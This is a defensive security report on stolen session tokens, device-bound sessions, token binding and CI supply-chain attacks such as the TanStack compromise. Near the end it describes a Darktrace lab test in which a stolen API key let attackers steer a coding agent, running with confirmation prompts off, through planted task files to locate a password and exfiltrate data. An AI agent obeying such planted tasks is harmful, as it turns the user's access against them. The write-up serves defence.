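| What the site does | When the stolen copy stops working | Time available to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more until the session ends | 21:00 | 11 h 20 min |
| Cancels the token when the engineer logs out at 18:00 | 18:00 | 8 h 20 min |
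| Requires a new login every four hours and replaces the token | 13:00 | 3 h 20 min |
| Requires a new login every four hours but keeps the same token | 21:00, if the engineer logs in again at 13:00 and 17:00 | 11 h 20 min |
| Requires a touch of the key before each sensitive action | 21:00 for ordinary pages; fails at once for the protected actions | 11 h 20 min, with less to steal |

The mistake in the fourth row is easy to make. In NIST's scheme, a successful second login resets the session's time limits, but replacing the session secret is optional. If the site keeps the old secret, then when the engineer touches the security key at 13:00, the time limits are also reset for the thief's copy.

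Single sign-on can also defeat a second login. Many companies have staff log in once to a central service, called an identity provider, which confirms their identity to every other application. When an application's session expires, it sends the browser back to the identity provider. NIST warns that the identity provider may still have a live session and confirm the user's identity again without prompting them. A thief who has copied the identity provider's cookie would therefore pass the second login. To prevent this, the application has to request the time of the user's last authentication and reject it if it is too old.

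Even a well-built second login fails if the malware is still on the laptop at 13:00, because it can copy the new token too. Three hours may also be far more than the thief needs, since the ARTEX theft took five minutes. Asking for a touch of the security key before each dangerous action seems more useful than shortening the session, at least against a thief working from another machine. It makes sense to protect actions whose effects outlast the session, such as creating a token, adding a key or publishing a release.

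### CircleCI, January 2023

CircleCI runs build jobs for other software companies and stores the secrets those jobs use. On 16 December 2022, malware infected the laptop of one of its engineers, and the company's antivirus software did not detect it. According to the company's incident report (CircleCI, 2023), the malware stole the cookie for a single sign-on session that the engineer had opened with two-factor authentication. The thief could then impersonate the engineer remotely.

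The engineer's job included creating access tokens for production systems, so the thief could reach those systems too. The thief explored the systems on 19 December and copied data on 22 December, including customers' stored settings, tokens and keys. CircleCI had encrypted the data, but the thief took the encryption keys from a running process.

On 29 December, a customer reported suspicious activity on GitHub to CircleCI. The company shut down the engineer's access on 4 January, 19 days after the infection, and told all its customers to replace their secrets. When it published its report, fewer than five customers had told it of break-ins at other services. CircleCI said it had no way to know whether anyone had used the other customers' secrets.

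CircleCI doesn't say whether the second factor was a hardware key or a code. The attack would have worked against either, because the malware stole the session cookie created by the login. CircleCI also doesn't say how long the session lasted or when the malware took the cookie, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a 12-hour limit would have helped.

Afterwards CircleCI cut the number of employees with access to production and added further authentication steps for those who kept it. It said these measures would help prevent unauthorised access even if someone stole another session. It also planned to make permissions shorter-lived, so that a stolen token would be less useful to a thief.

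### Are hardware keys therefore pointless?

A second factor is still worth paying for despite the CircleCI breach, because most attackers don't already have malware on an engineer's laptop. Password spraying and phishing take little effort and work from anywhere, and a company that drops its hardware keys makes both worthwhile again. The keys' benefit will probably shrink as more companies adopt them and attackers turn to tokens, which is a reason to protect the tokens as well.

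Hardware keys also make it easier to recover from a theft. Suppose malware copies everything it can from two laptops. One engineer logs in with a password and a code generator that runs on the laptop, and the other uses a password and a hardware key. The company removes the malware and cancels both sessions. The thief can log straight back in as the first engineer, using the copied password and the code generator's secret, until the company changes them. The thief can't log in as the second engineer, because the private key never left the device. (The company must still look for tokens and extra login keys that the thief created in the meantime.)

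This advantage depends on where the private key is stored. Passkeys use the same WebAuthn login, but many are stored in a password manager or synced through a cloud account. *An Analysis of Attack Vectors Against FIDO2 Authentication* notes that KeePassXC, for example, keeps them in an encrypted file on the laptop, so malware that copies the file and breaks the encryption can steal them. NIST does not allow keys that can be copied this way at its strictest authentication level. For an engineer who can sign or publish software, a separate device is worth the small extra trouble.

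## Making stolen session tokens useless

Software alone can't reliably stop malware from copying cookies on any operating system, according to Google's announcement, *Protecting Cookies with Device Bound Session Credentials* (Ackerman, Rubery and Ehinger, 2026). But a service can make a copied cookie fail on another machine by tying the session to a private key that stays in the laptop's hardware. The draft web standard Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) does this for browser cookies, and other standards do it for programs. For tokens that can't yet be bound this way, a company can shorten the time a copy works and require a fresh login for the most damaging actions.

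### How a device-bound session works

The private key is stored in a security chip, which is usually a Trusted Platform Module (TPM) on a Windows machine and the Secure Enclave on a Mac. The chip signs data on request, but software can't extract the key. Each session gets its own key, so websites can't use the keys to track a person from site to site.

Rubery, in *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)*, Google's guide for web developers, uses an example with a ten-minute cookie:

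1. The user logs in, perhaps with a hardware security key. The server sets an ordinary cookie and adds a header to its response that invites the browser to bind the session.
2. The browser gets the chip to generate a key pair and sends the public key to a registration address on the site, in a signed message.
3. The server stores the public key with its record of the session and replaces the ordinary cookie with one that lasts ten minutes.
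4. For those ten minutes, the browser sends the cookie with each request as usual, without signing anything.
5. When the browser next needs the cookie after it has expired, it holds back the user's request and contacts the site's refresh address.
6. The server replies with a challenge.
7. The chip signs the challenge, and the browser returns the signature.
8. The server checks the signature with the stored public key and issues another ten-minute cookie. The browser then sends the request it held back.

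A thief who copies the short-lived cookie can use it from anywhere until it expires, but can't renew it, because the key that signs the challenge is in the employee's laptop. The employee never sees a prompt.

The ordinary cookie from step 1 would last 30 days in Rubery's example. Replacing it in the browser doesn't invalidate copies, so the server must also stop accepting the old value. Otherwise, malware that copies the cookie just before step 3 would have a month's access.

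Signing every request would close the ten-minute gap, but the chip is slow and other programs on the machine share it. Rubery warns that too many refreshes can exceed the chip's rate limits.

An earlier standard, Token Binding, also tied cookies to a key. It required changes to both the application and the software that encrypts web connections, and few browsers adopted it, according to Weeden and Ho, two IBM engineers who edited a FIDO Alliance white paper on token theft. *Protecting Auth Tokens* (2023) recounts that Chrome's original version kept each site's secret in a plain file next to the cookie database. Malware able to copy the cookies could presumably have copied that file too. DBSC avoids both problems by leaving most of a site's login code alone and using the chip.

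### Where DBSC works so far

W3C published its first public draft of DBSC on 21 August 2025, and the details could still change. In February 2026, when Google's engineers asked for approval to release it, W3C's architecture reviewers still had objections. Their main objection was that the browser, not the server, decides when to refresh the cookie. They predicted this would make DBSC easier for its first users to adopt but harder to adapt later. Google's engineers replied that the alternative would require too much rewriting at large sites and in web frameworks, and went ahead (Chromestatus, 2026, *Intent to Ship*).

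Google announced on 9 April 2026 that Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) were publicly available in Chrome on Windows. The announcement names Chrome 146, but Google's *Chrome Enterprise and Education release notes* (2026) list a gradual rollout from version 145. On 28 May, Google made DBSC generally available for Google accounts in Chrome on Windows. It is on by default for companies that use Google Workspace, and administrators can't turn it off, according to Google Workspace's *Prevent account takeovers with Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC)* (2026). Administrators can see in their audit logs when a session is bound.

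Support on Macs is less dependable. The release notes list a gradual rollout from Chrome 147, but in August Google was still keeping some Macs in a control group, with the service that creates the keys switched off. On those machines, Chrome reads the site's invitation and then stops without an error message, as the security researcher Scott Helme found on his own Mac (Helme, *Device Bound Session Credentials lands in Chrome on macOS*).

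Microsoft lists DBSC among the new features of Edge 147. *Device Bound Session Credentials (DBSC) explained* (Delitz, 2025), a vendor's guide updated since its publication, reports that Apple had announced no plans to support DBSC in Safari by October 2026. Google intends to support every platform Chrome runs on, but the February launch covered only Windows. If an AI developer's engineers work mainly on Macs and Linux machines, DBSC may therefore protect only some of them.

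The website has to support DBSC as well. Helme's company, Report URI, which collects security reports from websites, enabled it for 1% of logins on 25 July and for all of them on 1 September. Helme (2026) reports in *We rolled out Device Bound Session Credentials to every Report URI login* that 67.7% of the site's active sessions were bound about three weeks later. Most of its users are developers and security professionals, so the figure may be a fair guide to an AI developer's staff but not to the general public. Helme believes Report URI was among the first sites outside Google to use DBSC in production.

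More sites may follow as web frameworks add support. Version 11 of Microsoft's .NET framework includes an experimental implementation, according to *Device Bound Session Credentials in ASP.NET Core* (Balliauw, 2026), and Report URI has published its own code for sites written in PHP. Okta, whose login service many companies use, took part in Google's trials, but its customers may not have the feature. A company has to check its own login service, code host and cloud console one by one.

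Google's evidence that DBSC works in practice is thin. Ackerman and colleagues report a "significant reduction in session theft" for protected sessions, but they give no figure and don't explain how Google measured the reduction. Some thieves may have moved on to unprotected accounts. That would still benefit the protected users, but it would be weak evidence of what happens once most accounts are protected. Google could probably publish better evidence, since a control group like the one on Macs allows a direct comparison.

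### What gets past the binding

Malware can use a bound session on the employee's own machine. It can also send each new ten-minute cookie to the thief, who can then work from elsewhere, but only as long as the malware keeps sending them. W3C hopes that forcing malware to stay active on the machine will make it easier to detect, though antivirus software missed the malware in the CircleCI breach.

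Malware that is already present when the employee logs in can defeat the binding altogether. According to W3C's draft, an attacker who has replaced or tampered with the browser can register a key that isn't in the laptop's chip, or one in a chip that the attacker controls. The server can't detect this because DBSC doesn't report the condition of the device. Google is working on a way to bind sessions to a key the employee's company already trusts, such as one on a hardware security key, which should make this attack harder.

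Single sign-on gives attackers another way to get a usable session. Suppose an engineer has a bound session with the company's identity provider, and malware then infects the laptop. The malware opens a second application, and the identity provider signs the engineer in without a prompt because its own session is still live. The application then sends the browser a request to bind a new session, and the malware supplies its own key, which the thief can copy. The new session is properly bound, but it works on the thief's machine.

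W3C's remedy is for the application to require the key that the identity provider's session already uses. The identity provider gives the application a fingerprint of the public key, and the browser reuses the key only if the fingerprint matches and each site has published a file naming the other. This remedy depends on the laptop being uncompromised when the engineer logged in to the identity provider. In April 2026, Google still described linking sessions this way as under development.

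Some single sign-on logins don't bind the session to the user's device. Helme's *Everything I learned shipping Device Bound Session Credentials* describes this problem at Report URI. A login that arrived from an identity provider counted as coming from another site, so Chrome left the session cookie out of the registration message. The server rejected the message, and Chrome didn't try again for that session. Report URI fixed this by waiting until the user's next page before offering to bind the session.

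A site's own fallback can also undo the protection. Chrome may skip a refresh if the site's refresh address is down or the chip is busy. Rubery suggests that sites avoid logging people out in these cases by keeping a long-lived cookie alongside the short-lived one and requiring the short-lived one for sensitive operations. The long-lived cookie is an ordinary bearer token, so a thief who steals it can do anything the site allows with that cookie alone.

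These defenses don't help when the service issues the token directly to the thief. If an employee typed a thief's device code into the genuine login page, the service would bind the new session to the thief's machine, and the thief could use it normally.

### Tokens for programs and command-line tools

DBSC covers cookies in browsers. Programs and command-line tools usually send an access token with each request, and they need a different method.

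Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP), defined in RFC 9449, works much like DBSC except that the program signs every request. The program generates a key pair. When it asks for a token, it includes a signed proof containing its public key, and the login server ties the token to that key. Each later request carries the token and a new proof containing the request's method and address, the time, a unique number and a hash of the token. The receiving service checks the signature, confirms that the token is tied to that key, and checks the other details against the request. The login server also ties refresh tokens held by apps on people's machines to the program's key.

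Under DPoP, a stolen token doesn't work by itself. A copied proof is of little use because it is valid for only one HTTP method and URL and soon expires. Malware on the client machine could create proofs with future timestamps and send them to the thief. A server can prevent this by requiring each proof to include a random value that the server recently issued.

DPoP is only as secure as the storage for its private key. The standard does not require a security chip, and a tool that saves the key in a file beside the token has the same flaw as Chrome's old Token Binding. Weeden and Ho advise developers to use operating system functions that prevent programs from exporting the key.

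Certificate-bound tokens, defined in RFC 8705, work only over an encrypted connection made with the same certificate that was used to obtain them. The program proves its identity with a certificate when it connects to the login server, which puts a hash of that certificate in the token. When the program later presents the token to another service, the service checks that the connection's certificate matches the hash. This suits servers and internal tools, because the company can issue their certificates itself. Weeden and Ho consider it a poor fit for phone apps, where each copy would need its own certificate.

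Token protection is a policy in Entra, Microsoft's login service for businesses. A registered device holds a long-lived refresh token tied to a key on that device. With the policy on, Entra refuses sign-ins that use a refresh token not tied to a device in this way. The policy has mainly covered Microsoft's own desktop apps, such as Outlook and Teams, so it would not protect an npm token on the same laptop.

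Most tokens that developers handle every day are still bearer tokens, including GitHub personal access tokens, npm publishing tokens, Hugging Face access tokens and the API keys of the main model providers. Owners can limit some of them to certain network addresses, which makes a stolen copy harder to use elsewhere. Programs that use AWS access keys sign each request with the secret and never send it. But the secret is often stored in a plaintext file, and a thief who has the file can sign requests too.

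Coding agents' logins seem to have the same weakness. The Aoki infostealer collects these tools' session files, which suggests that stolen copies work. Until the companies that issue these tokens adopt something like DPoP, their customers can only shorten the tokens' lifetimes, narrow their permissions and keep them off laptops.

### Shorter sessions and fresh logins

Most login services let an administrator shorten sessions in a few minutes. But people then have to log in more often, which makes them less likely to question a login prompt. Long uploads and training jobs can also fail halfway if they depend on a person's session. It makes sense to give these jobs their own short-lived credentials and to set the length of each session by what it can reach. For example, a session that can publish software should end the same day, while one that only opens the company's lunch menu can reasonably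 last two weeks.

Even a short or bound session leaves time for a thief to create an unbound token that works for months. To protect against this, AI developers should require a fresh touch of a hardware security key before anyone creates a token. They should require the same before anyone approves an app, changes who can publish, or downloads model weights. For most engineers, this would mean a few extra touches a week.

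### Device checks and revocation signals

A device-health check tests whether the company manages a machine and whether the machine meets the company's rules, such as having an encrypted disk, a current operating system and active antivirus software. Google Workspace recommends combining DBSC with context-aware access, its feature for enforcing such rules. A check made only at login doesn't stop someone from using a cookie copied afterwards, so the service needs to repeat the check during the session. Infected machines can also pass, as the CircleCI engineer's laptop might well have done.

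Revocation signals help once somebody notices a problem. An application normally trusts its own session until it ends, even if the identity provider has disabled the employee's account. Under the Shared Signals Framework, an OpenID standard, one service can send another a signed message when it ends a session, when a user's credentials change or when a device stops meeting security requirements. The receiving application can then cut off access within seconds or minutes instead of hours.

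Both services have to support the standard, and the application has to act on the message. Acting on it is harder with stateless tokens, because the application must either check each token against a list of revoked sessions or make tokens expire very quickly. Google has offered the framework to selected partners in a closed beta, according to Particle.news' *Google Strengthens Workspace Security With Device-Bound Sessions and Reporting Transparency*. The signals can't help until someone notices the theft, and CircleCI, for example, got its first warning 13 days after the infection.

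### How much time a thief gets

In a hypothetical example, an engineer logs in at 09:00 on a Monday, and malware first copies the session cookie at 10:00. Nobody notices, and the engineer doesn't log out. In the second column, the malware copies the cookie once and stops. In the third, it keeps sending new cookies to the thief until 13:00. The bound session lasts 14 days, and the site accepts only the ten-minute cookie.

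| Session | Thief's time after one copy | Thief's time if malware runs until 13:00 | Cost to the engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days, ordinary cookie | 13 days 23 h | 13 days 23 h | About 26 logins a year |
| 12 hours, ordinary cookie | 11 h | 11 h | About 240 logins a year, one each working day |
| 14 days, bound, with a ten-minute cookie | At most 10 min | At most 3 h 10 min | About 26 logins a year, plus up to 48 refreshes in an eight-hour day |

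Cutting the session from 14 days to 12 hours removes about 97% of the thief's time. The bound session does much better against a thief who copies the cookie only once. That copy would work for about five minutes on average, since the malware could take it at any point in the cookie's life. The ARTEX theft showed that five minutes can still be enough.

The refreshes could take more of an engineer's time than the logins. If a login takes 20 seconds, an engineer with a 12-hour session spends about 80 minutes a year logging in. Helme recorded one refresh that took 1.2 seconds. If all 48 refreshes in a day held up a page for that long, the engineer would lose about a minute a day on that site, or nearly four hours a year. But the browser can refresh the cookie before it expires, so the engineer may never have to wait. Helme doubts that any of Report URI's users noticed the change.

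Faults in the site's code are a more serious problem. During its beta, Report URI's server sometimes received a request that the browser had sent with the previous cookie while a refresh was still under way. The server treated the cookie as stolen and logged the user out. The site now accepts the previous cookie until its original expiry time.

### What to deploy first

The measures that need no new software can come first, because they also protect machines that don't support DBSC:

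1. Shorten the sessions that can publish software, change production systems or reach model weights, and replace tokens that never expire.
2. Require a touch of the hardware security key before anyone creates a token or changes who has access. This stops most thieves from turning a few minutes' access into months.
3. Turn on DBSC at the identity provider, if it offers it, since a cookie from there opens many other applications. The code host and cloud console come next, followed by the company's own websites.
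4. Start with a small share of logins on the company's own sites and increase it in steps. Report URI went through 1%, 10%, 25% and 50% over about five weeks.
5. Once nearly all managed laptops can bind their sessions, refuse unbound sessions for the most sensitive applications. Until then, a browser without DBSC will quietly get an ordinary cookie.
6. Use DPoP or certificate-bound tokens for internal command-line tools, and ask outside suppliers when they will support them.
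7. Connect revocation signals and repeated device checks as each service supports them.

A company with few Windows machines may want to move step 6 ahead of DBSC, at least for tools it wrote itself.

### Testing with a copied token

A setting that shows session binding is on is weak evidence that the server will reject a copied cookie. At Report URI, an ordinary page request once loaded the session data before registration finished, then saved the old version over the new one. This erased the server's record of the binding, so the server accepted the cookie alone. No error appeared, and the logs still showed a successful registration.

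A more reliable test uses a test account and two machines that the company owns:

1. Log in on the first machine and confirm that the browser has bound the session. Chrome shows this in the Application tab of its developer tools, according to Clubic's *Sur Mac, Google renforce Chrome contre le vol de cookie de session*.
2. Copy all the site's cookies, including any long-lived ones, into a clean browser on the second machine. The session will probably work there at first.
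3. Wait until the short-lived cookie has expired, then load a sensitive page on the second machine. The site should refuse it, while the first machine carries on working.
4. Repeat the test with binding turned off. The copy should now keep working. If it doesn't, something else, such as a check on network addresses, may have caused the refusal in step 3.
5. Repeat it for a single sign-on login, after a browser restart, after each new release of the site, and with the refresh address blocked.

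The test should run over a real network. Report URI's false logouts were common on the live site but took two hours to appear even once on a developer's own machine, where a refresh takes a few milliseconds. Testers should also leave a tab open until the whole session has expired. Report URI's refresh address at first redirected such tabs to the login page, which left them blank indefinitely in Chrome. Returning an "unauthorised" error instead fixed the problem.

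For a command-line tool, the tester copies the whole credentials folder to the second machine and makes a harmless request, such as listing the account's projects. If the request succeeds, the tool's login is a bearer credential in practice, even if the supplier advertises DPoP. The tester can then revoke the token and repeat the request every minute until it fails, which shows how long a thief could keep using a stolen token after the company revokes it.

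## Keeping secrets off laptops and out of build jobs

Most of the tokens and keys that developers use can't yet be tied to one machine, so an AI developer has to leave less for malware to find on a laptop or in a build job. The work goes in this order:

1. Find the secrets stored on laptops, in source repositories and in the build service.
2. Cancel those that nobody needs, and narrow what the others can do.
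3. Give automated jobs a workload identity in place of the stored secrets they still use.
4. Keep third-party code out of any job that can publish or sign.

A company that skips to step 3 may gain little, because npm keeps accepting old tokens alongside the new method until the owner turns them off.

### Finding and cancelling stored secrets

Malware searches the places where developers keep secrets, so its search lists make a good checklist for finding and removing them. In May 2026, attackers published infected versions of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. According to OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), the malware looked for npm tokens in the .npmrc settings file, GitHub tokens in three places, SSH keys, and the credentials of several cloud services. The security firm Hunt.io told The Hacker News (2026) that related malware from the same campaign also read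 every environment variable and took credentials from running containers. An AI developer should add coding agents' session files, shell command history and old support tickets to the checklist.

Scanning tools find secrets by their format. PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, starts every API token with "pypi-", so GitHub can spot a leaked token in a public repository and PyPI can cancel it automatically. Private repositories and laptops need their own scans, which should cover each repository's whole history, because deleting a secret from the latest version leaves it in the earlier ones. Scanners easily miss passwords with no fixed prefix, so a clean scan is weak evidence that there are no secrets.

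The owner then has to cancel each unneeded secret at the service that issued it, because deleting the file leaves any copies of the secret usable. Jobs that still need a token can often use one with fewer permissions. For instance, a job that only installs private packages can use a read-only token.

### How a job gets a token without a stored secret

With workload identity, a job proves what it is each time it needs access. Package registries call their version trusted publishing. The proof follows OpenID Connect (OIDC), a standard for signed statements of identity. The owner first tells the registry which job to trust, for example the workflow file release.yml in the repository octo-org/example. PyPI's *Internals and Technical Details* describes what happens at each release:

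1. The job asks its build service, such as GitHub, for an identity token.
2. GitHub signs a statement that names the repository, the workflow file and other details of the job.
3. The job sends this statement to PyPI.
4. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, then compares the details with every trusted publisher on its records.
5. If they match, PyPI returns an API token that lasts 15 minutes and covers only the projects that trust this job.
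6. The job uploads the package with that token.

Optimism's *Stop rotating npm tokens delete them* describes the same exchange with npm, where the token lasts minutes, covers a single package and is never stored. Larson, of the Python Software Foundation, says the purpose is to reduce the need for long-lived credentials. The method is well established. More than one million files have been published to PyPI this way, according to Python Enhancement Proposals, the design documents for the Python language.

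A name alone is poor proof of identity, because a stranger can sometimes register a name its owner has given up. PyPI therefore also checks the repository owner's permanent GitHub ID number. npm ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful release, which must happen within two days.

Once a test release has worked, the owner should choose npm's setting "Require two-factor authentication and disallow tokens" and revoke the old tokens. Until recently, some projects had a reason to keep a token because npm allowed only one trusted job per package. GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) announced the end of that limit in September, and npm now allows ten.

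A project's trusted publishers on PyPI also need review when staff change, because PyPI attaches them to the project, and removing an engineer from the project leaves in place any that the engineer set up.

npm's version works only on machines hosted by GitHub, GitLab or CircleCI. An AI developer that builds on its own hardware can pass the finished files to a small hosted job that does nothing except publish them.

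For cloud access, the role behind the workload identity also needs tight limits, which were missing in the Nx theft.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack already used trusted publishing when attackers published malware through it on 11 May 2026. TanStack's *Postmortem* gives the sequence of events, with times in UTC.

The day before, the attacker made a copy (a fork) of the project's main repository and named it "configuration" so that it would not appear in searches for forks. The attacker then added a script of about 30,000 lines under a false identity that imitated Anthropic's Claude. At about 10:49 on 11 May, the attacker opened a pull request (a proposal to merge a change) titled "WIP: simplify history build".

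GitHub normally holds back jobs on a newcomer's pull request until a maintainer approves them, and TanStack's main test job did wait. But two other jobs used a trigger called pull_request_target, which skips that approval and runs jobs in the context of the main repository. One of them had to build the proposed change to measure the size of the finished code, and at 11:11 it ran the attacker's script.

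The script altered the job's store of downloaded libraries. When the job ended, GitHub saved the store as a cache so later jobs would not have to download them again. The script had arranged for the cache to carry the label that TanStack's release job would look for. By 11:31 the attacker had emptied the pull request, closed it and deleted the branch, but the 1.1 GB cache remained.

Almost eight hours later, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix, which started the release job. The job restored the poisoned cache, and the attacker's programs ran during the build. Because the job had permission to request identity tokens, the programs could take one from the memory of GitHub's worker process. They used it to publish packages directly to npm.

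The project's tests failed, so the release job skipped its publishing step, but npm still received infected packages at 19:20:39. A second merge started another run of the job, and npm received more at 19:26:14. In total, the attacker published 84 versions of 42 packages. npm accepted them because the token came from the right workflow file in the right repository.

Outside researchers raised the alarm about 20 minutes later. TanStack had no alert on its own releases. It also could not remove most of the bad versions, because npm doesn't let an owner remove a version that other packages depend on. Instead, it marked them as deprecated, which warns users but doesn't block installation. It finished doing this 1 hour and 43 minutes after the first release, according to DEV Community, a site for programmers. npm's staff had to remove the files.

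By then the malware was spreading by republishing other packages that its victims maintained. DEV Community puts the total at more than 170 packages. Mistral AI, a French AI developer, found infected versions of its software development kits on npm and PyPI. The attack also reached two OpenAI employees' devices and Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. Outside investigators found no evidence of tampering in the code Grafana delivers to users, according to the company's *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident*.

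TanStack wrote its account on the day of the attack, before confirming from the logs that the size-measuring job had saved the cache, so its description of that step was partly a reconstruction. The project also named the cache as the attack route in later statements.

### Why a short lifetime did not help

A 15-minute token is useless to a thief who finds it in a log the next day, but the TanStack malware was already running where GitHub created the token and could use it immediately. In the second run, npm received the packages six seconds before the job finished. A one-minute lifetime would probably have been long enough for the attack. Such malware may also be able to get more tokens. PyPI warns that a thief with an identity token can keep exchanging it for API tokens until the identity token expires.

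The TanStack attacker extracted an npm trusted publishing credential from memory, so these credentials can be stolen from any job that runs malicious code. GitHub's *npm trusted publishing with OIDC is generally available* (2025) had claimed that they "cannot be exfiltrated or reused", and npm's documentation still said in November 2026 that nobody could extract them.

PyPI's *Security model and considerations* gives the safer advice to treat a trusted publisher like an API token. Code that an engineer wouldn't trust with the project's API token shouldn't run in the publishing job.

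### Separating the jobs

On GitHub's own machines each job starts on a fresh computer, so malware in one job can't read the memory of another. A developer can use this to keep third-party code away from the credentials:

| Job | Code it runs | Credentials | Shared cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking outsiders' changes | The outsider's code and its dependencies | None | None that a release can read |
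| Building and testing a release | The company's code and its dependencies | None, or a read-only token for private packages | None |
| Publishing | The upload tool | Identity token for the registry | None |
| Signing | The signing tool | Permission to request a signature | None |

PyPI recommends that the publishing job have only two steps, one to fetch the finished files from the build job and one to upload them. On GitHub, only that job should have permission to request an identity token. GitLab's identity tokens specify the pipeline but not the job within it, so the registry cannot use them to distinguish a test job from a publishing job.

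With this layout, the TanStack malware would have run in the build job and found no token to steal. The failed tests would then have kept the publishing job from starting, so the attack would probably have failed.

A more careful attacker could still have succeeded. Malware in the build job can alter the finished files, and an uncompromised publishing job will upload them if the tests pass. TanStack considers itself lucky that the payload broke its tests. Separating the build and publishing jobs therefore works best when release builds also start without a cache and a person approves the result.

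TanStack had tried to separate its jobs. The job that built outsiders' changes had read-only permissions, but GitHub saves caches with an internal token that those permissions don't affect. Release jobs on the main branch could also use that cache. Anyone checking a similar setup should look for storage that both kinds of job can reach, including caches and machines that keep files between jobs. *TanStack weighs invitation-only pull requests after supply chain attack* (Anderson, 2026) reports that TanStack partly blames GitHub for letting caches pass between the two kinds of job.

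npm's own example for GitHub turns caching off but installs dependencies, builds, tests and publishes in a single job. A developer who copies it would run every dependency next to the publishing token.

The workflow file also needs protection, because by default anyone who can commit to the repository can change what the publishing job does. *After cyberattacks* (Masiero, 2026) reports that TanStack plans to let only core maintainers change its workflows and to require an automated scan of them. GitHub can also hold a job until a named reviewer approves it. If that approval comes between building and publishing, the reviewer can inspect the finished file.

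### Pinning dependencies to exact hashes

Separate jobs limit what a malicious dependency can reach, and pinning makes one less likely to get in. Pinning a dependency means recording its exact version and the hash of its contents, which JavaScript projects do in a lockfile. The command `npm ci` installs only what the lockfile lists and stops if a downloaded file has a different hash, so a job that uses it won't pick up a malicious release published an hour earlier.

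Build jobs also use ready-made steps, which GitHub calls actions, from other people's repositories. Many projects refer to an action by a tag such as "v6". The action's owner, or an attacker who takes over the repository, can move a tag to different code, whereas a commit hash always refers to the same code. OpenAI's signing job referred to an action by tag when the infected Axios release reached it, and TanStack switched to commit hashes after it was attacked.

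The TanStack case also shows that a hash in a cache's label does not make the cache safe to load. The label on the poisoned cache contained a hash of the project's lockfile. The release job used that hash to choose which cache to load, but the hash did not verify the cache's contents, and anyone could compute it from the public lockfile.

The second mistake is trusting a commit because its address names a familiar repository. The infected packages loaded their malware from an address that named TanStack's repository and an exact commit. That commit was in the attacker's fork, but GitHub serves commits from forks under the original repository's name. Reviewers should therefore confirm that a commit belongs to one of the named repository's own branches.

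Pinning also leaves the question of when to accept an update. An engineer who refreshes the lockfile during an attack pins the malware.

### Waiting before installing a new version

A minimum release age setting makes the package manager ignore any version younger than a chosen age. pnpm, an alternative to npm's own installer, added it first, in version 10.16. npm followed in version 11.11, according to *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) in Adventures in Nodeland, a newsletter whose author maintains widely used JavaScript packages.

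If a bad version stays up for W hours and the setting is T hours, an installer can fetch it for W − T hours, or not at all if T is at least W. The table shows this window for the infected Axios and Nx versions.

| Minimum age | Time when Axios could still get in | Time when Nx could still get in |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 3 h | 5 h 20 min |
| 1 hour | About 2 h | 4 h 20 min |
| 3 hours | About 0, with no margin | 2 h 20 min |
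| 6 hours | 0 | 0, with 40 min to spare |
| 24 hours | 0 | 0, with 18 h 40 min to spare |

Even a six-hour wait would have blocked both, but a day is safer because the wait has to last until somebody removes the files. The TanStack versions stayed installable after researchers had reported them.

People also noticed these attacks quickly. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, went unnoticed for about five weeks in 2024, and few companies could hold back every update for that long. TanStack warns that an attacker who hadn't broken its tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer.

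Waiting before installing new releases gives researchers and automated scanners time to find malware. This can work even if everyone waits, because they examine releases as they appear and don't need someone to be infected first. Outside researchers found the TanStack malware.

A minimum age for new releases also delays security fixes. If a company updates its dependencies once a week, a fix waits 3.5 days on average. A 24-hour minimum age raises the average to 4.5 days, and a seven-day minimum raises it to 10.5. An extra day is acceptable for most fixes, but it is too long for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting, especially since the published fix shows other attackers where the flaw is.

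A sensible policy is to wait at least 24 hours after a package version is released before installing it, and perhaps seven days in jobs that sign software, with exceptions for urgent fixes. pnpm lets an owner exempt named packages from the wait. Before granting an exception, someone should compare the new version with the previous one, because an attacker can label malware an urgent fix.

### Protecting the laptop

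Program allowlisting lets a laptop run only software that the company has approved by signer or hash. It works well against unfamiliar downloads. Attackers posing as a real company got the Axios maintainer to install malware, and the same campaign asked the newsletter's author to install "review software" from a direct link. An allowlist would probably have blocked such a program.

Allowlisting is weaker against infected libraries, which run inside programs that developers need. The TanStack malware brought its own copy of Bun, a legitimate program for running JavaScript. An allowlist without Bun could have stopped the malware, but a company whose engineers use Bun would already have approved it. Engineers also compile new programs all day, and nobody can list these in advance. Many companies would have to exempt the folders where engineers compile them, and malware can run from those folders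 too.

Isolated development environments close part of this gap. The engineer installs libraries and runs the project inside a container, a virtual machine or a remote computer that holds the project's files and little else. This leaves no browser cookies, SSH keys or cloud logins there for an infected library to steal.

Sharing the engineer's whole home folder with the environment removes the protection, so the environment should receive only the project folder, and the engineer should upload code from outside the environment. A machine rented from a cloud provider should also have an identity with almost no rights, because any program on it can usually request the machine's cloud credentials from a local address called the metadata service, as the TanStack malware did.

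An isolated environment mainly keeps malware in one infected library from stealing every credential the engineer has. The malware can still alter source code in that environment, and editor extensions may run outside it, on the laptop.

### Separate credentials for coding agents

A coding agent often runs with the engineer's own logins, so malware that controls the agent gains all of the engineer's access. Help Net Security's *Stolen Claude API keys can turn Claude Code into a remote-controlled implant* describes how researchers at the security firm Darktrace tested what an attacker could do this way. They assumed that the attacker had already compromised a developer's machine and found a Claude API key on it.

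The researchers used the key to create a store of text files on Anthropic's platform. They wrote tasks in one file. Claude Code, running on the compromised machine with its confirmation prompts turned off, read them and wrote the results in another. Over nine tasks on a simulated company network, the agent found a password, worked out which account it belonged to and uploaded a 1 GB file. All the results travelled through the address that Claude Code normally uses, so a rule blocking unfamiliar addresses would not have stopped the theft.

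This was a laboratory test, and Darktrace had not seen the technique in real attacks. The technique needed a stolen credential that could reach the text store. A standard API key could do so, but the OAuth credentials issued at login could not.

Darktrace recommends OAuth or workload identity where a platform offers them, and otherwise short-lived keys with narrow permissions. An AI developer can apply this by giving each agent its own account on the code host, with access to one repository and permission to propose changes but not to merge or publish them. Giving each engineer and tool a separate key also lets the company revoke one key without stopping everyone's work.

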